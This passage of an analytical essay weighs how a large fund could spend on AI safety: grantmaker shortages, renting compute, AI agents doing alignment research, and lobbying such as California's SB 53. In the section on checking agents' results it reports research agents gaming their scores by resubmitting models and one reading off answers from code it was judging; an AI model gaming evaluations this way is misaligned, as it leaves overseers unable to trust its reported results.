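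Uneven pay rises can also move people from one safety group to another. *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* compared pay at AI safety non-profits in 2023 and found that organisations of similar size paid different salaries for equivalent roles, probably because some had richer funders. METR has already faced the complaint that it hires from the same small community as everyone else. A METR employee replied that only two or three colleagues had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining, but a critic recognised about half the staff list as people who had been around the field for years.

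Critics also worry that high pay harms research itself. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* (2026) warns scientific institutions against copying the technology industry's competition for star researchers, and favours giving junior researchers the resources they lack. In AI safety, high pay may also attract people who will leave for the next high offer. That risk is more a reason to interview carefully than to keep salaries low, since low pay drives away committed people too. The case for higher pay is strongest for research managers, security specialists, heads of operations and people who can train several others, because they are scarce.

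### Too few grantmakers

Someone has to find and judge these projects. In March 2026 a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated, with low confidence, that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants. Three investigators on Coefficient Giving's technical safety team directed $140 million in grants in 2025, or about $47 million each.

A later count shows money growing faster than staff. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 11 funders with about 109 AI safety staff, 70 of whom work at Coefficient Giving. It projects that these funders will give roughly $1.8 billion in 2026, more than three times the 2025 total. The OpenAI Foundation has only two of these staff for an expected $250 million. Not all the staff investigate grants, some money is counted twice, and many of the figures are guesses.

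Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving argues in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new hire there would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year and might direct $100 million. Without that hire, he writes, the money usually goes unspent for another year. He was recruiting when he wrote this, but his figures are in line with the technical team's grantmaking in 2025. The fund would need about 21 investigators to grant $1 billion a year at that team's rate. Paying each $500,000 a year would cost about 1% of the money they granted.

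Commenters on the post found its argument hard to reconcile with other evidence. One had been a temporary adviser to Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, where outsiders study applications for a month or two and then allocate millions of dollars. The commenter named five groups, including METR and MATS, that could each use another $10 million well. Coefficient Giving could also make quick judgements if they are good enough, and if they aren't, the Survival and Flourishing Fund may be doing harm.

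Muehlhauser replied that groups he rates highly can still lack money because they want donors other than Coefficient Giving, would spend the extra money on work below its standard, or are waiting for its staff to assess them. A new fund could help fill the first and third kinds of gap, giving established groups the outside money they want without repeating years of investigation. Once those gaps are filled, spending more would be harder. Muehlhauser added that new grantmakers would mostly design missing projects and recruit founders, which takes far longer than reading applications.

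Hiring grantmakers is slow because the job demands an unusual mix of skills. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says there is no well-developed route into the profession and that employers want both AI safety knowledge and professional experience. According to Muehlhauser, Coefficient Giving has hired successful grantmakers straight from university, but it can take only as many as its senior staff can manage. Rejected applicants complained in the comments that the field keeps announcing a shortage while rejecting qualified people. A shortage of managers could explain why organizations need more grantmakers but still turn qualified applicants away.

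More staff seem to help. A member of Coefficient Giving's technical team reported that the team had roughly tripled its headcount and its grants within a year, with about the same benefit per dollar, though that estimate of benefit is the team's own.

### Ways around the shortage

Regranting spreads decisions among more people by giving trusted individuals their own budgets to grant as they judge best. Manifund, a public regranting platform, can make a grant within days. In 2025 it made 234 grants worth $6 million, an average of about $26,000. At that average, granting $1 billion a year would take about 39,000 grants. Regranting suits individuals and new projects, and it lets a large funder see which regrantors choose well. *We're building Grantmaking.ai* describes a platform with the same aim, where newcomers can prove themselves before anyone trusts them with large sums.

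Tallinn's S-process handles larger sums. Each adviser draws a curve for each applicant, showing how valuable additional funding would be. If a group could use $1 million very well but would struggle to use a second million, its curve drops sharply after the first. The software gives each adviser a share of the budget and spends it in small steps. Each step goes to the group whose next dollar that adviser values most, counting what the other advisers have already given. This applies the allocation rule from the two-use example to dozens of organisations at once. One enthusiastic adviser can secure a grant that a committee would have voted down, which helps unusual projects but also allows one person's mistakes to be funded.

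The Survival and Flourishing Fund made 89 grants totalling $35 million this way in 2025. A newer fund, Lightcone Commons, plans four rounds a year with less work for applicants and advisers. Both rely on applications, so neither can fund an organisation that doesn't exist.

*Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reports that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they want done, including policy advice in many important countries and software to secure the development of frontier models. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* now seeks founders directly, and Catalyze Impact runs an incubator whose companies include Luthien, which is turning Redwood's line of research into usable products. Small early grants have succeeded before. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a students' side project that later became MATS, which had five fellows in its first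 cohort and no permanent full-time staff at the time. About a tenth of MATS alumni have since co-founded organisations, including Apollo Research. Many new groups will fail, so the fund should expect to start dozens to get a few that can each spend $20 million a year well.

Past prizes in AI safety have mostly paid for ideas and tests, although prizes are meant to pay only for success. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest on getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people would prefer a different answer. It drew 197 proposals and paid $274,000 to 56 of them, but none solved the problem. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $100,000 for important tasks on which larger language models do worse. Its judges awarded 11 third prizes and no first or second prize, and several of the trends later reversed in still larger models. SafeBench, a $250,000 competition for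 safety tests, gave one of its top awards to Cybench, which Coefficient Giving had already funded.

A billion-dollar prize would attract more effort, but it needs a winning condition that experts can check. Nobody has such a test for whether a superhuman system will stay under control. A prize could reward a narrower goal, such as finding a harmful objective that judges have hidden in a model. Even then, experts must read the entries, and these judges come from the same small group as the grantmakers. Small teams would also need grants to pay salaries while they compete, because prize money arrives only at the end.

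### Does safety research help AI companies more than it reduces risk?

The most uncomfortable example is a technique that safety researchers helped invent for training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published it in 2017. Companies later used it to turn raw text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT, which set off much of the current race. Also in 2017, Coefficient Giving, under its old name, granted OpenAI $30 million. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post thinks the grant looks "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight".

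Defenders of the research can answer that companies wanted obedient products and would have found the technique themselves. If so, the research did both less harm and less good than it seems to have done. A grant that produces a result one year before a company would have reached it brings the protection forward by a year, and perhaps the sales too. Labs already do some safety work for commercial reasons, so the fund should assume they will pay for methods that make models more reliable or more obedient.

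This objection applies much less to independent testing. A company has little reason to publish evidence that its own model cheats. METR published such evidence about an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Companies also have less reason to pay for work on catching models that try to deceive their developers, at least until such deception costs them money. Developers can train a model to score well on a test, but keeping the tasks private reduces this risk.

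Fellowships are a harder case because many MATS alumni join the safety teams of frontier labs, which have the money to recruit and train people themselves. If a lab would have hired someone just as good without the fellowship, the donor has mainly subsidised its recruitment. The fund gets more for its money from fellows who go to independent testers, government institutes and new organisations. It can ask programmes to report those placements separately before it renews their grants.

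## Buying computing power for safety teams

Renting chips is easier than hiring researchers. A donor with $1 billion could rent tens of thousands of chips, which makes computing power a tempting use for money that can't be spent on hiring. How far it lowers existential risk depends on what work safety teams would use the chips for, and on whether they can do that work on the models most relevant to the risk.

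### Which experiments need many chips

Theorists need hardly any computing power. People who test released models mostly pay a company to query them over the internet, so the models run on the company's computers. Experiments on small models are also cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that make small models behave better. The agents tried 1,601 methods, each with about half an hour of training on one Nvidia H200 chip. That comes to about 800 chip-hours, or $3,000 to $5,000 at late-2026 rental prices for a similar chip.

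Other experiments cost far more. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in large models, or only when an AI agent works on a task for days. Chen and colleagues expect that researchers would need many long runs to observe it reliably. A month-long run on 1,000 chips costs about $2.5 million.

For many questions, access to a model's weights matters more than chips. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who holds them can retrain the model, look inside it or strip out its safeguards. Some developers publish theirs, but frontier labs keep the weights of their best models secret. Outside teams therefore study weaker models, and their results don't always carry over to the best ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a training method that did extremely well on small open models but brought no statistically significant improvement on Claude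 Sonnet 4. Even a non-profit with 40,000 chips could not have run that second test without working with Anthropic, because it would not have had the weights.

### What $1 billion buys

The H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, is the usual benchmark for rental prices. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $1 billion buys 400 million chip-hours, enough to run about 46,000 chips for a year. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price on one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, so a fixed budget bought 28% fewer chip-hours after five months.

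Renters without a long contract usually pay more. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives a market median of about $3.39 an hour, though Narahari writes for a company that rents out chips. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges $5.97 an hour for chips booked in advance, according to the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

| Type of rental | Price per chip-hour | Hours for $1bn | Chips for a year |
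|---|---|---|---|
| Round-number example | $2.50 | 400 million | 46,000 |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | 426 million | 49,000 |
| On-demand median, late 2026 | $3.39 | 295 million | 34,000 |
| AWS advance booking, October 2026 | $5.97 | 168 million | 19,000 |
| Most expensive on-demand offers | $12.29 | 81 million | 9,300 |

A buyer this large might not get the median price. SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity for every type of chip was sold out in early 2026, so an order for 34,000 chips would probably need a contract signed months ahead.

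Even $1 billion is small compared with one frontier lab's computing budget. Anthropic spent about $50 million a day on computing in the first half of 2026. A $1 billion programme would match 20 days of that spending, and the whole fund about 200 days. Anthropic spends part of that money on serving customers, so the gap in research computing is smaller, but the fund still couldn't keep up with a frontier lab by renting chips.

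### Credits, clusters and public schemes

The simplest method is to give research groups cloud credits, which are prepaid balances with a computing company. Groups can start quickly, and the fund can stop at any time and can tell from unused credits when a group needed less than it asked for. But small groups pay high prices, and each must work out how to run large jobs.

A non-profit could instead buy chips and share them. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists H100 cards at $25,000 to $35,000 each, without a server. Suppose that servers, power and staff bring the full cost to $60,000 per chip over four years. A chip in constant use costs $1.71 an hour, and one idle half the time costs $3.42 per hour of use, about the same as the on-demand median. To get below the $2.35 contract price, the non-profit would have to keep its chips busy at least 73% of the time. Research groups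 rarely use computing that steadily, and newer chips would outclass these well before four years were up. The non-profit could rent out idle hours, although the customers might be AI companies. The best argument for a shared cluster is that its engineers could help small groups run experiments they would never attempt alone.

Public schemes are a third option. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. The project offered grants of up to £1 million, plus up to £5 million in AWS credits across the scheme. At AWS's price in the table, those credits would rent fewer than 150 H100s for a year. A donor who adds money to such a scheme can rely on its reviewers and so needs fewer grantmakers, who are scarce. But the donor gives up control over which projects get funded, and the government might cut its contribution in response.

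### Paying labs, and the promise OpenAI made

Labs already have the model weights, chips and engineers, so the fund could pay them to do safety work they would otherwise skip. It might pay for better physical security at data centres, or for computer time for outside researchers to study unreleased models. Charitable money can legally go to companies, and Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* mentions several ways to provide it, including narrowly defined grants, interest-free loans that a company repays only under certain conditions, and advance promises to buy a product.

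Cheap safeguards are the most promising. At early 2026 spending rates, a safeguard that added 1% to Anthropic's computing bill would cost about $180 million a year, while one that added 10% would cost $1.8 billion and empty the fund in under six years. Neither figure includes the sales a lab would lose if the safeguard delayed a product.

The donor also has to make sure the lab delivers. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for this work.

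OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 people ten months later, after both leaders resigned in the same week. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to 20% and that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One said nobody had defined the 20%, so it could have meant 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year.

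Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote in the *New Yorker* in 2026 that four people who worked on or closely with the team put its actual share at 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest machines. When Leike complained, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, told him the commitment had never been realistic. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes these passages, along with Leike's description of the promise as "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work.

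OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that it was still honouring the commitment, which it said had always covered safety efforts across the company. In the original announcement, OpenAI did say it expected many teams to contribute, and the four years don't end until July 2027. But it committed the computing power to controlling superintelligence, not to safety work in general, and called the new team its main research bet on that problem. It also gave outsiders no way to check the total.

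A donor's contract to buy computing power for a lab's safety team should name the type of chip, the number of hours in each quarter and the person who decides what runs on the chips. An outside auditor should read the usage logs, and the donor should pay only after each quarter's hours have been delivered. The contract should also record how much the lab was already spending on the same work, so that the donor can check whether the donation adds to it. An investor might be able to attach similar conditions to a purchase of shares.

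### How much outside teams could use

The forum post that estimated the cost of hiring star researchers in late 2025 also included a rough guess that safety research could use about $100 million of computing power a year. That would rent about 3,400 H100s year-round at the median on-demand price. The post reported that researchers outside the labs rarely felt short of computing power, while those inside said they found it very useful to have plenty. Researchers outside may not feel short because they plan only the experiments they can afford. They may also lack the engineers and supplier contracts that large experiments require.

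This estimate makes a big difference to how much the fund should spend. Under the allocation formula, the next dollar after the first $1 billion does one-eleventh as much good as the first dollar if absorptive capacity is $100 million a year, and half as much if it is $1 billion a year.

The same post named one use that might absorb almost unlimited money: running AI agents that do safety research themselves. In late 2025 the author thought this didn't work yet, but by the following spring it had begun to succeed on some problems.

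### What AI agents can research

In its April 2026 study, Anthropic had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on a problem that stands in for people supervising an AI system smarter than they are. A weak model teaches a stronger one, and the aim is for the strong model to end up better than its teacher. A score of 0 means the strong model does only as well as its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Their best method then failed to help Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic notes that a computer can grade results on this problem, which is not true of most alignment research.

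Chen and colleagues' August study, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, covered ten faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models for up to 48 hours, sharing their results with each other. The score combined three to five public tests, and a method scored zero unless it improved results on every one. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers threw out any method that made a model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

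For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on an extra test that the agents didn't know about. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the researchers' ideas on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher. But the comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents' entry was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by chance.

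In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten faults, and Sonnet 5 was working to raise the model's score on that same audit.

Agents did much worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers, so it could not find the answers online. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a model was trained on. The model had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded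 its work as conference submissions. They gave one submission 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help, but they showed poor judgement. They gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours on the basis of small tests, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats. A bigger budget would not have fixed these problems, since both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, although the agents' instructions encouraged them to use it. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

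Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had done the work. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better.

For problems where results can be clearly scored, though, teams could usefully spend far more than $100 million a year on agents. At $22 per agent-hour, $1 billion buys 45 million hours of agent research, compared with the total of about 2.8 million hours a year worked by the roughly 1,400 people in the field. A lack of new ideas may not limit this research either, because Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea.

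### Checking the results

People still have to check whether the agents' results are right. If an expert needs one hour to check ten hours of agent work, checking 45 million agent-hours a year would take about 2,300 full-time experts, more than the whole field employs. At $300,000 each, they would cost nearly $700 million a year, or about 40% of the combined budget for agents and checking. Kirgis and colleagues covered only two papers because each took days of an expert's time.

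AI reviewers might reduce the load. In the same study, they found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

Agents sometimes cheat, which adds to the work. In the August study, a monitor caught agents breaking the rules in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier score. In the April study, one agent noticed that it could run the code it was supposed to judge and read off the answer. Anthropic caught these cheats too, but agents that tried harder to hide their cheating might succeed.

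Honest agents could also mislead people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could produce a convincing but false case that a dangerous model is safe. Researchers can't release a very powerful system to see whether it causes a catastrophe, so they rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests. People often misjudge what such evidence proves. Training agents to win human approval makes this worse, because it removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

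Agents built from the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5% chance that they share a blind spot that hides the flaw, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%, and running a thousand more tests of the same kind won't bring it below that.

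The fund should therefore increase its spending on agents only as fast as people can check the work. It could pay independent groups to write tests that the agents never see, and to replicate the best results on larger models from different developers. Labs would have to cooperate on the most important replications, since only they have the models' weights.

### Could the money speed up AI as well?

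A lab that receives money for safety can spend less of its own on safety. Suppose the fund pays $100 million for safety computing and the lab then cuts its own spending on the same work by $70 million. The fund has bought only $30 million of extra safety work, and the lab has $70 million to spend on anything, including more capable models. For Anthropic, $70 million is about 0.4% of a year's computing bill at the early-2026 rate, so wasting the fund's money is a bigger problem than speeding up capabilities. The fund could reduce the waste by paying only for computing hours above an audited baseline. It could avoid most of the waste by giving the computing power to independent teams, because they have no frontier models to build.

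Independent teams can still help AI companies by accident. Chen and colleagues published their code, and other people could use the same kind of agents on tests of programming or scientific skill. Capabilities research may gain more from automation than safety research does, because its results are generally easier to measure, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. Extra computing power for everyone could therefore widen the gap between what AI systems can do and what people know about controlling them.

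The fund would buy computing power only for safety teams. A billion dollars a year is about 6% of Anthropic's computing bill and ten times a late-2025 estimate of what outside safety teams could use, so spending it would change safety research far more than it changed the labs. It would also affect chip prices far less than the largest technology companies do. The choice of projects matters more, and the fund should give its computing power first to work that companies have little reason to pay for themselves, such as catching models that deceive their developers.

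## Lobbying governments

Lobbying means trying to persuade legislators or officials to make, change or block rules, such as a law requiring AI companies to use a safety method they could otherwise ignore. In the invented example of a research grant, a useful result had only a 20% chance of adoption. A law could raise that close to 100%, including at the labs least interested in safety. The American government matters most here because most frontier labs are American.

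### What the money pays for

Lobbying money mostly pays for people. Legislators' offices are small and cover every subject, so a group gains influence by bringing them finished text that defines which models a bill covers, who checks them and how large the fine is. Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI policy work for the research group Rethink Priorities, thinks this drafting is badly neglected. According to his review, spending on getting safety ideas adopted is less than 10% of spending on research. He also cites Jason Green-Lowe, who led an advocacy group himself and estimated from LinkedIn profiles that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate.

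Money also buys access. Michael Beckel of the campaign group Issue One told Fortune (2026) that companies want "friends in Washington who will listen". Groups usually get access by hiring people legislators already know. Green-Lowe's group, the Center for AI Policy, had a three-person lobbying team led by someone with more than 16 years' experience in the House of Representatives. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group that favours AI rules, has tried relying on expertise instead. According to the political data service Legis1, the firm it added in January 2026 assigned it two first-time federal lobbyists.

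The rest goes to building coalitions. A legislator can more easily support a bill that unions, parents' groups and local businesses also want. But each ally has its own priorities, and a bill that was first about catastrophic risk can end up mostly about children's chatbots.

### How California's SB 53 became law

California's SB 53 grew out of an earlier bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, build in a way to shut the models down, and pay for outside audits. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that bring it to a legislator and help write it. SB 1047's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund and Encode, a youth-led AI policy group. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September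 and asked a group of academics for advice.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in early 2025 with protection for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it. In June, Governor Newsom's experts recommended more transparency and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener added both in July, which made it harder for Newsom to veto the bill.

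In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom, asking California to treat companies that met federal or European commitments as compliant with the state's rules. In early September, legislators removed from the bill a requirement for independent audits, which technology companies had opposed. Anthropic endorsed the bill days later, and Newsom signed it on September 29.

The law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These companies must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on computing every half hour at its early-2026 rate.

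Nobody can say exactly what each side spent, because California's filings list the bills an employer lobbied on but give only one total for all of them. The known figures suggest a very uneven contest. Encode had three full-time staff at the time, while Meta put $20 million into a California super PAC. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*.

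Small groups helped write a California law that binds some of the richest companies in the world, though they failed to keep its audit requirement. Both the provisions and the compromises in one state's law can spread to other states, and New York borrowed much of California's. Its legislature passed the stricter RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law and reduce the fines.

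### How much a charity may spend

Section 501(h) of the tax code contains the optional formula that caps a public charity's lobbying spending at $1 million a year. The formula applies the rates below to the charity's annual spending on its charitable work, including lobbying.

| Part of annual spending | Share the charity may use for lobbying | Amount this adds |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
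| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Next $15.5 million | 5% | $775,000 |
| Everything above $17 million | 0% | Nothing |

A charity that spends $100 million in a year can spend up to $1 million of it on lobbying. At most a quarter of that can go toward urging the public to contact legislators. The charity owes a 25% tax on any excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if its lobbying spending averages more than 150% of the limit over four years.

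A 501(c)(4) organisation with the same $100 million can spend all of it on lobbying for its social purpose. However, donations to it are not tax-deductible as charitable gifts, which could cost a donor with enough income taxed at the top rate up to about $35 million.

A charity can spend more on lobbying in total if it spreads its spending over several years. If it spends $10 million a year for ten years, its lobbying limit is $650,000 a year, or $6.5 million in total. Ten independent charities that spend $10 million each could reach the same total in a single year, but organisations under common control have to share one limit. A charity outside the formula might be able to spend more. In 1955, an American appeals court accepted a share below 5% as insubstantial, and 5% of $100 million is $5 million. But no rule guarantees that figure, and a charity can lose its tax exemption over a single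 year of excessive lobbying.

Private foundations face a stricter rule. If a foundation earmarks a grant for lobbying, it owes a 20% tax on that amount. It can still pay for the other parts of a project that includes lobbying. For a $1 million project with $200,000 of lobbying in its budget, the foundation can give up to $800,000.

These limits are less restrictive than they look because the tax definition of lobbying covers only legislation. A charity can spend freely on comments about proposed regulations and on technical advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing. The academics' report that shaped SB 53 wasn't lobbying either. A large donor can therefore fund research and technical advice through a charity, and direct lobbying through a separate 501(c)(4). Coefficient Giving's sister organisation, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, has hired four lobbyists through an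 outside firm, according to Legis1.

### What companies and safety groups spend

*AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) reports that 11 large technology companies spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025 on all issues, including taxes and privacy. The blog The Counterfactual treats that total as lobbying by the AI industry and compares it with $310,000 by the CAIS Action Fund, which is only one safety group. The resulting ratio of about 340 to one is therefore misleading.

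Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives a better figure for the first side, reporting that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. Four groups that favour safety rules appear to spend a little over $2 million a year together, if the totals in the table are spread over the periods they cover. That makes the ratio closer to 60 to one.

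| Organisation | Period | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| 11 large technology companies | 2025 | Over $105m, all subjects |
| 11 technology and AI companies, with trade groups | January–June 2026 | $41.8m, all subjects |
| Nvidia | July–September 2026 | $2.15m |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $2.11m |
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | $1.53m |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | April 2024 to early 2026 | $2.81m |
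| Center for AI Policy | Eight filings since 2024 | $531,720 |
| CAIS Action Fund | 2025 | $310,000 |
| Encode, through an outside firm | Three filings | $90,000 |

The half-year total comes from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The third-quarter figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), which warns that Nvidia uses a different accounting method from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Center for AI Policy's total is from Legis1, and Encode's is from Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*.

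Companies also have far more lobbyists than other groups do. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, counted every pairing of a lobbyist with a client that lobbied on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2025. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 6,110 pairings, and universities, unions and advocacy groups accounted for the rest.

The companies that lobby on AI don't all want the same thing. Hospitals and retailers lobby about how they may use AI, which has little to do with extinction. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and its subjects included export controls and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Counting Anthropic's spending as opposition would overstate the resistance to safety rules.

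Lobbying is one of the few areas where the fund could match the spending of the largest technology companies. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI spent about $18.7 million on 324 lobbyists, many of whom also had other clients. Matching them at that rate would cost about $75 million a year, or 0.75% of the fund. It is less clear whether more lobbyists would change any laws.

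### Does lobbying work?

The most famous estimate of the return on lobbying concerns a 2004 law that let American multinationals bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of about 5% instead of 35%. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) found that 93 companies spent $283 million lobbying for the law and saved $62.5 billion in tax, or more than $220 for every dollar spent. This estimate attributes the law entirely to lobbying, although Congress might have passed it anyway.

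*Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) found a much smaller return. An extra dollar of lobbying was associated with $6 to $20 of tax savings. The study compared each company's lobbying with its tax rate in the following year. This design is better because it compares companies with themselves over several years, but a company may also lobby more when it already expects a tax change in its favour.

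Karam Kang's 2016 study of the energy industry used the energy bills of the 2007–08 Congress and the industry's lobbying on them to estimate how lobbying spending changed each policy's chance of becoming law. The spending had a very small effect, but companies still earned an average return of over 130% because the policies were worth so much to them.

Other research finds that money often doesn't change policy. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) chose 98 issues at random from those lobbyists were working on in Washington and followed them for four years. Policy didn't change in about 60% of cases. The side with more money was hardly more likely to win, partly because wealthy groups often opposed each other and partly because blocking a change is much easier than making one.

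Experiments on lobbying legislators give mixed results. In New Hampshire, Daniel Bergan randomly chose which legislators would receive emails from supporters of a smoke-free workplace bill, and the emails raised support by roughly 20 percentage points. But *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four experiments in two state legislatures in which direct lobbying had no measurable effect.

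Examples from AI are weaker evidence. Nvidia raised its federal lobbying from $640,000 in 2024 to about $5 million in 2025, and the Trump administration then relaxed limits on its chip sales to China. The Counterfactual cites this as proof that lobbying works. But Nvidia's chief executive also had direct access to the president, and the administration negotiated a share of the sales revenue for the government. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a company's spending doesn't show that it changed a decision.

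### What carries over to a group that wants regulation

The huge returns companies get from tax lobbying are not a good guide to the returns from lobbying for AI safety. A narrow tax provision has few organised opponents, and the companies that lobby for it get the money. An AI safety group asks for rules that rich companies may oppose, on behalf of people who mostly don't know about the bill.

Climate policy is a closer comparison. *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) studies a bill to cap American carbon emissions that failed in 2010. It uses share prices and betting odds on the bill to estimate which companies the bill would help or hurt, and then models the effect of their lobbying. Together, all sides spent more than $700 million, and the paper estimates that this lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%, because companies that expected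 to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. That is about $54 million per percentage point, but this is a crude guide because supporters and opponents partly cancelled each other out.

The value of a campaign depends on how much it raises a law's chance of passing and how much the law lowers existential risk. The table uses invented values for both effects to show the cost of averting one basis point of existential risk with a $75 million campaign.

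| If passed, the law lowers the risk by | Campaign adds 1 point to its chance | Campaign adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | $7.5bn | $1.5bn |
| 0.1 percentage points | $750m | $150m |
| 0.5 percentage points | $150m | $30m |

Lobbying for a weak law reduces little risk per dollar, even when the lobbying works well. Lobbying for a strong law could compete with technical research, for which Sempere's median estimate is $27 million per basis point of risk reduced, but it would also attract stronger opposition. The best opportunities may be state campaigns, which are cheaper and where small groups have already won. An extra lobbyist also makes more difference in a legislature where the companies have only a few.

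Safety groups can also have the advantage of defending existing policy. Congress declined twice in 2025 to override state AI laws, as Legis1 notes, and President Trump then issued an executive order aimed at limiting them. A group that defends SB 53 in Congress only needs legislators to do nothing. If companies win a federal law that cancels the state rules, the same group will have to persuade Congress to act. The lobbying budget should therefore fund the defence of existing state laws first.

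### Labs that ask for rules themselves

Some labs now say they want regulation. Anthropic has said so for years, and OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, according to Reuters. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

If these companies sincerely support a national law, the fund's lobbying will make less difference to whether it passes. Suppose the law has a 60% chance of passing with their support and a 62% chance if the fund lobbies too. The fund's lobbying then adds two percentage points, however prominent its lobbyists are.

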